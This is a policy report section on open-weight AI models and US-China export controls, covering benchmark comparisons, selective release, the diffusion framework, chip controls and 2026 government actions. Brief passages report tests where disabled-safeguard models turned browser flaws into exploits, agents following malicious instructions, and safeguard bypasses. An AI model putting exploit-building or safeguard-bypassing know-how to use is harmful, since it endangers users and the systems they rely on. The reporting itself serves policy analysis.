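The gap was smaller a year later, although a Chinese model still led. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, compared models on an index that combines many tests. On 3 December 2026, the best open model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, and the best American one was Amazon's Ergo, released two days earlier. A publicly available closed model had first reached Kimi's score 93 days before 3 December and Ergo's score 177 days before, which put the American model about three months behind the Chinese one. Amazon (2026) published other comparisons when it released Ergo.

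| Test | Kimi K3.1 Pro (Chinese, open) | Ergo (American, open) | Best closed model compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka's index | 337 | 323 | Claude Fable 5.2: 368 |
| DeepSWE (software engineering) | 77.9 | 74.2 | Claude Opus 5.5: 71.3 |
| AutomationBench-AA (agent tasks) | 73.3 | 70.0 | Claude Opus 5.5: 69.5 |
| Terminal-Bench Science 0.1 (scientific tasks) | 35.7 | 21.3 | GPT-6 Astra: 67.9 |
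| Amazon's private software tasks | 58.6 | 65.4 | Claude Opus 5.5: 85.3 |

Amazon also ranked Ergo first among open models on FrontierSWE v2, another software engineering test, but in the table Ergo beats Kimi only on the tasks Amazon drew from its own businesses. Amazon kept these tasks out of Ergo's training data but designed Ergo for this kind of work. Both open models did better than Claude Opus 5.5 on two of the public tests, though Amazon didn't include Claude Fable 5.2, the leader on Raschka's index. EconoTimes' *Amazon’s Ergo Tops U.S. Open-Weight Agent Rankings at 1,108* (2026) describes another ranking, for agent tasks, which placed Ergo fourth among open models and first among American ones. Ergo led the next American model, Thinking Machines Lab's Inkling 2 Small, by only four points.

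### Benefits that rivals share

In an April 2024 comment to NTIA, Withers raised the main objection to counting these benefits as American gains. He agreed that open models help with research, customisation and independence from suppliers, but argued that they "do not differentially bolster" American security, because people in other countries can run, evaluate and build on the same weights.

The objection applies to much of the evidence above. Chinese engineers can read the papers that Miller and colleagues collected and download the same models. The PLA can also run a model on its own machines and have several contractors compete to maintain it. Withers expected rivals to gain more, partly because the United States led in 2024, but that lead has since disappeared among open models. Kimi is ahead of Ergo on most of these tests, so China has little to gain from downloading the best American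 open model. Stanford HAI reports that many American companies now use Chinese open models.

The objection does not apply to benefits that depend on how well a country uses a model. The same model is worth more to a country with more researchers to study it, more software companies to adapt it and more chips to run it. The United States has many of all three. But releasing more open models would not produce the maintenance savings that Dahlgren hoped for unless the Pentagon also wrote contracts that let competing firms retune its models.

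The Pentagon also has fewer open models to choose from than the PLA. PLA units can ask for DeepSeek or Qwen, as their purchasing notices show. The Pentagon could hardly build a command system on Chinese weights, so it needs open models from the United States or an ally. For now, a release like Ergo probably adds more to the Pentagon's options than to the PLA's. If an American company released an open model far better than Kimi, the PLA would have more to gain from it, and Withers's concern would apply again.

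Open models can still give the United States influence abroad even if Chinese laboratories download them, because a ministry in another country can still build on an American model, hire people who know it and buy American cloud services to run it. That influence depends on whether the ministry chooses an American model or a Chinese one. Most such choices favored American developers when Llama was the usual starting point, but by early 2026 most people adapting an open model were starting with a Chinese one.

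## What did the think tanks recommend on controlling model weights?

Early recommendations assumed that the best open models were American, so Washington could influence how capable a model China could download. Analysts proposed four main policies.

| Policy | What it restricts | Whom it binds | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selective release | Publication of the most advanced American models | Nobody, unless Congress makes it law | China catches up, and little is left to hold back |
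| Export controls on weights | Sending weights abroad | Companies that hold the weights | Foreign developers publish weights that are just as good |
| Controls on compute | Chips, chipmaking tools and rented computing power | Chipmakers and data-centre operators | Smuggling, or good Chinese chips |
| Promotion of American open models | Nothing | Nobody | Companies keep their best models closed, or China benefits too |

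### Selective release

In his April 2024 comment, Withers suggested that while the American lead lasted, the government could encourage the spread of models near or slightly ahead of China's and discourage the release of the most advanced ones.

Suppose a single index measures every model. The best American model scores 100, the best Chinese model scores 60, and "slightly ahead" means five points. American companies could then publish models that score up to 65. A year later, the best American model scores 120 and the best Chinese model scores 105, so the ceiling is 110. The United States is still ahead, but the range of scores at which models must stay closed has shrunk from 35 points to 10. Companies could now publish the model that scored 100, which the policy kept closed a year earlier.

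The ceiling can also rise without China training a new model from scratch. A Chinese laboratory could download the American model that scores 65 and fine-tune it until it scores 67. If that counts as a Chinese equivalent, the ceiling rises to 72, and a Chinese laboratory could do the same with the next American release. The policy would need a rule on whether such derivatives count.

Kimi K3.1 Pro scores 337 on Raschka's index for December 2026, so the same five-point margin would put the ceiling at 342. The best American open model, Ergo, scores 323, well within the limit. Claude Fable 5.2 would be above it at 368, but Anthropic already keeps that model closed. The policy would hardly change what American companies do now.

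However, an overall score can hide a large gap in one dangerous skill. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes July tests in which British and American government institutes asked an earlier model, Kimi K3, and the best closed models to turn 41 known flaws in a browser component into working attacks. The closed models managed to run code of their choice in about 20 of the 41 cases on average, and Kimi K3 did so in none. The testers had switched off the closed models' safeguards, which anyone holding the weights could also do. A ceiling based on dangerous abilities would therefore be more restrictive than one based on a general index.

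Withers also advised the government to check regularly which private datasets adversaries had, because a state could use such data to fine-tune a model after its release.

Withers expected market pressures to widen the gap between open and closed models, leaving less for the government to do. Training costs were heading past $1 billion, laboratories were becoming more secretive, and good data was harder to get. Mistral, which had published its earlier flagship models, kept Mistral Large closed. Most of the strongest American models did stay closed, but Chinese laboratories kept publishing theirs, and by December 2026 the best open model was only about three months behind the best closed one.

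### Export controls on weights

The ENFORCE Act, a House bill introduced in May 2024, would have given the Commerce Department explicit authority to control exports of AI systems that endanger national security. Congress did not pass it before the session ended in January 2025, and that month the department imposed export controls under its existing powers instead.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) required a licence to export the weights of any closed model trained on more than 10²⁶ operations. The bureau used training compute as a stand-in for ability and said it would consider better measures as they appeared. By the rule of thumb that training takes six operations per parameter per token, a model with a trillion parameters reaches the threshold after about 17 trillion tokens. Llama 13B used less than a thousandth of that compute,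 so the 10,000 chips that could in principle have trained it in a day would have needed about three years to reach 10²⁶ operations.

The bureau would normally refuse a licence unless the weights were going to one of 18 close allies, such as Japan, Germany or the United Kingdom. If they met security conditions, companies based in the United States or those countries could move weights without a licence to most of the world, but not to China. The rule also covered closed models that foreign companies trained on chips made with American technology. The bureau did not restrict smaller models because copies were already stored around the world and foreign developers offered similar ones.

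The bureau exempted published weights of any size. It knew of no open model above the threshold, and it judged the best open models less powerful than the best closed ones. Following NTIA, it concluded that the benefits of open release outweighed the risks "for now". It also let users train a published model further without a licence, using up to 2 × 10²⁵ operations or sometimes more. That is more than ten million times the compute in the earlier fine-tuning example.

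The rule also exempted closed models that were less capable than the best published model from any country, because no one would have reason to steal them. A strong release from DeepSeek or Moonshot would therefore have loosened the control on American companies, much as Chinese progress raises Withers's ceiling.

The rule placed no new limits on using a closed model through an app or a developer's service. It governed where the weights were stored, so it would not have stopped distillation.

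*The Open Weight Paradox*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that the framework exempted most of the weights it was meant to control, and that extending it would be hard because American law protects computer code as speech. A company could indeed avoid the licence by publishing its weights. But in January 2025 the models China had most reason to steal were closed, and the framework covered those. It could not control weights that a foreign developer chose to publish.

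The framework relied more on its chip controls than on its control on weights. In *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, a RAND paper published the day after the rule took effect, Heim (2025) explained that the framework used compute as strategic leverage. It limited how many chips most countries could buy and offered larger quantities to data centres that met its security standards.

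An April 2025 CNAS paper endorsed the framework's main security objectives but raised concerns about enforcement. It recommended that any revision match what officials could enforce, and warned that even a short pause in controls could let buyers stockpile and smuggle chips.

Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply, but shortly before then the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule, saying it would have stifled innovation and burdened companies. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*, the bureau told its officials not to enforce the rule and promised a replacement. Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Sends AI Action Plan Final Rule to OMB* (2026) reports that a final rule making the formal changes reached the White House for review only in February 2026, and the official agenda referred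 to rescinding "portions" of the framework.

In *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), a comment dated 15 May on the rule, FDD asked the bureau to tighten controls on chips and closed weights. It also asked for priority access for countries that screened foreign investment, protected university research and aligned their export controls with Washington's. FDD saw China's reliance on open models as a way around American controls, but did not propose controls on published American weights.

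Senator Josh Hawley proposed a bill to ban exporting AI models to China or importing them from there, including open models. Just Security's *Export Controls on Open-Source Models Will Not Win the AI Race* argues that export controls are poorly suited to open models. Developers would have to check who their users were, which they can't do if anyone can download the weights. China could still get the weights through theft or a middleman, and the controls would do nothing about misuse in the United States.

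The article proposes assessing each model before release. Developers would publish low-risk models freely and give only vetted researchers access to models that could, for example, help design a biological weapon. An independent body would oversee the developers' decisions. This approach would work at home and abroad, but it would bind only developers within the law's reach, and it depends on good testing, which was still rare in 2026. In the RAND paper *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) proposed ways to test open models for their particular risks and reviewed 37 model families released since the start of 2025. Only one family met all four of their main criteria, and most met none.

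### Controlling compute instead

Allen doubted that American companies could keep their technical secrets for long. His report for CSIS cites a former Google employee whom prosecutors charged with stealing AI technology, and hackers who took chip designs from Nvidia. Distillation is another way to copy a developer's work. Allen feared that AI might become like the drug industry, where copying a product costs far less than developing it, but without patents that a Chinese court would enforce.

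Allen suggested that advantage in AI might be shifting from secrets a company keeps, such as its weights, to assets it controls, such as its data centres. Given the same weights, the country with more chips can serve more users and let the model reason for longer on each question. He cited a Barclays forecast that inference would account for 70 percent of demand for AI compute by 2026.

If he is right, publishing weights gives away less than it seems to, as long as the chip controls remain effective. Small-scale use is an exception because it needs too few chips for the controls to matter much.

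Allen saw two ways the controls could fail. The first was smuggling. Journalists had found eight smuggling networks, each with completed deals worth more than $100 million. Some smugglers put copied serial numbers on other servers to fool inspectors. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which polices all exports with both civilian and military uses, had fewer than 600 employees and a budget of just under $200 million.

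The other danger was that China would produce enough good chips of its own. Government officials told CSIS that Huawei, working through shell companies, had obtained more than 2 million chip dies (the pieces of silicon that do the processing) from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC. Huawei's Ascend 910C uses two dies, and about three-quarters of the finished chips work, so the stockpile could yield around 750,000. Each reportedly does about 60 percent as much inference as an Nvidia H100:

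750,000 × 0.6 = 450,000 H100 equivalents

xAI's Colossus, the largest AI computing cluster at the time, had 200,000 H100s. DeepSeek reportedly found the Huawei chips unattractive for training, so the stockpile would help China more to run models, including downloaded ones, than to train new ones.

Allen thought export controls could slow China's progress but not stop it. He thought the worst policy was aggressive regulation with large loopholes and weak enforcement, because the United States would bear most of the costs and get none of the strategic benefit.

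Rented computing power was one such loophole, since Chinese companies could use chips abroad without importing them. According to Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios said Moonshot had built Kimi K3 with advanced chips it used directly and through clusters in Thailand. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, as Morrison Foerster explained in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

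There is some evidence that this will matter. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) cited unnamed sources who said Moonshot expected the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it lost all such access. That would delay future Chinese open models, but it wouldn't affect the ones people already have.

### Promoting American open models

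*America's AI Action Plan*, which the Trump administration published in July 2025, encouraged open models but left each developer to decide whether to release its weights. It proposed giving start-ups and academics easier access to large-scale compute and helping smaller businesses adopt open models.

Daniels and Dohmen recommended countering Chinese influence by supporting American open models more strongly, recalibrating export controls, and giving companies incentives to use permissive licences. A company that has a model's weights may not have the right to build a business on them. Kimi K3's licence, for example, requires companies that sell access to AI models and have annual revenue above $20 million to make a separate agreement with Moonshot before using the model commercially. An American model without such a condition would be easier for a foreign cloud provider to adopt, even if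 slightly weaker.

Subsidised compute and better licences might not persuade a company to publish a model that earns more when closed. Mistral, for example, kept Mistral Large closed. Brookings' *Why open weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) argues that rules penalising open models would make the problem worse, because they would favour closed developers at home and let other countries lead in open models.

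In 2024, promoting stronger American open models would have conflicted with Withers's policy of holding the best ones back. By December 2026 the two policies were largely compatible, because an American developer could improve on Ergo by 14 points without surpassing Kimi.

### The reversal of 2026

By then, American companies were downloading Chinese weights, and analysts began to propose controls on those. Remler's *Red Lines* (CNAS, June 2026) recommended that the Commerce Department publish a security assessment of every advanced Chinese system within 72 hours of its release, and that the federal cybersecurity agency issue alerts about such systems. Remler reported that AI agents based on DeepSeek's models were 12 times more likely to follow malicious instructions than agents based on American models.

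He developed the plan in Just Security in August. The government would test Chinese models and publish the results, write standards for a trustworthy model, and then restrict the hosting of models that did not meet them. He estimated that a government testing programme would cost $60 million a year. Its speed would depend partly on political will. When he worked at the State Department, he saw government testers assess DeepSeek's R1 within a week of its release, but the Commerce Department held the results for months.

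Remler pointed to the department's powers over foreign information technology as a basis for the restrictions. The department could act against a single developer, as it did in 2024 when it banned the Russian company Kaspersky's antivirus software, or against a whole category of products, as it did in January 2025 with Chinese technology in internet-connected cars. Either approach would bind American cloud companies and coding platforms but would not easily reach a company that ran a Chinese model on its own machines.

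Remler opposed an immediate ban because it would not remove copies already downloaded and, without published evidence, would look arbitrary to allies. Paskov and colleagues found so little adequate testing of open models that a strict standard could exclude many of them, including American ones.

The US government's most dramatic action on AI models in 2026 concerned closed ones. On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign person access to Claude Fable 5 or Mythos 5. This included foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. The order reportedly followed the discovery of safeguard bypasses that Anthropic considered minor. Because the company could not quickly separate foreign users from American ones, it switched both models off for everyone.

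Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* says the Commerce Department probably used its power to tell a company privately that a particular export needs a licence. The department had often used this power for chips, but never so broadly. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) also said that extending controls to models, and to access to them, was unprecedented. The 2025 framework had not restricted access through a developer's service. The June order restricted that access even though Anthropic was not sending its weights anywhere.

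In a letter of 26 June, the department let listed organisations use Mythos 5 again, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The following week it lifted the controls on both models, after Anthropic agreed to detect and address security risks and to cooperate with the government, DW reported. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, later told Congress that other agencies had not reviewed the order and that the law did not require them to, according to S&P Global (2026).

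The order showed that Washington could cut off a closed model within days, and it gave foreign customers a reason to prefer open ones. Woodward and Rogoyski note that businesses and governments in allied countries lost access without warning. They advise smaller countries to negotiate guarantees of access, run models on their own hardware and keep open models as a fallback. About a month after the order, Moonshot released Kimi K3.

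That fallback also depends on Beijing. The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026) cites a July Reuters report that China's Commerce Ministry had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) to discuss limiting foreign access to their most advanced models. The options included barring public release. Xi Jinping publicly encouraged open-source AI that month but also called for laws and monitoring to keep the technology secure. Beijing later announced draft export controls that CNAS analysts read as a possible move away from open weights.

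Chinese restrictions would weaken a main argument against American restrictions, that other countries would keep publishing equally good models, and would help American open models compete abroad. The PLA could still use the models that Chinese laboratories held back. Withers's policy would become harder to apply, because American officials could no longer download China's best model and test its capabilities.
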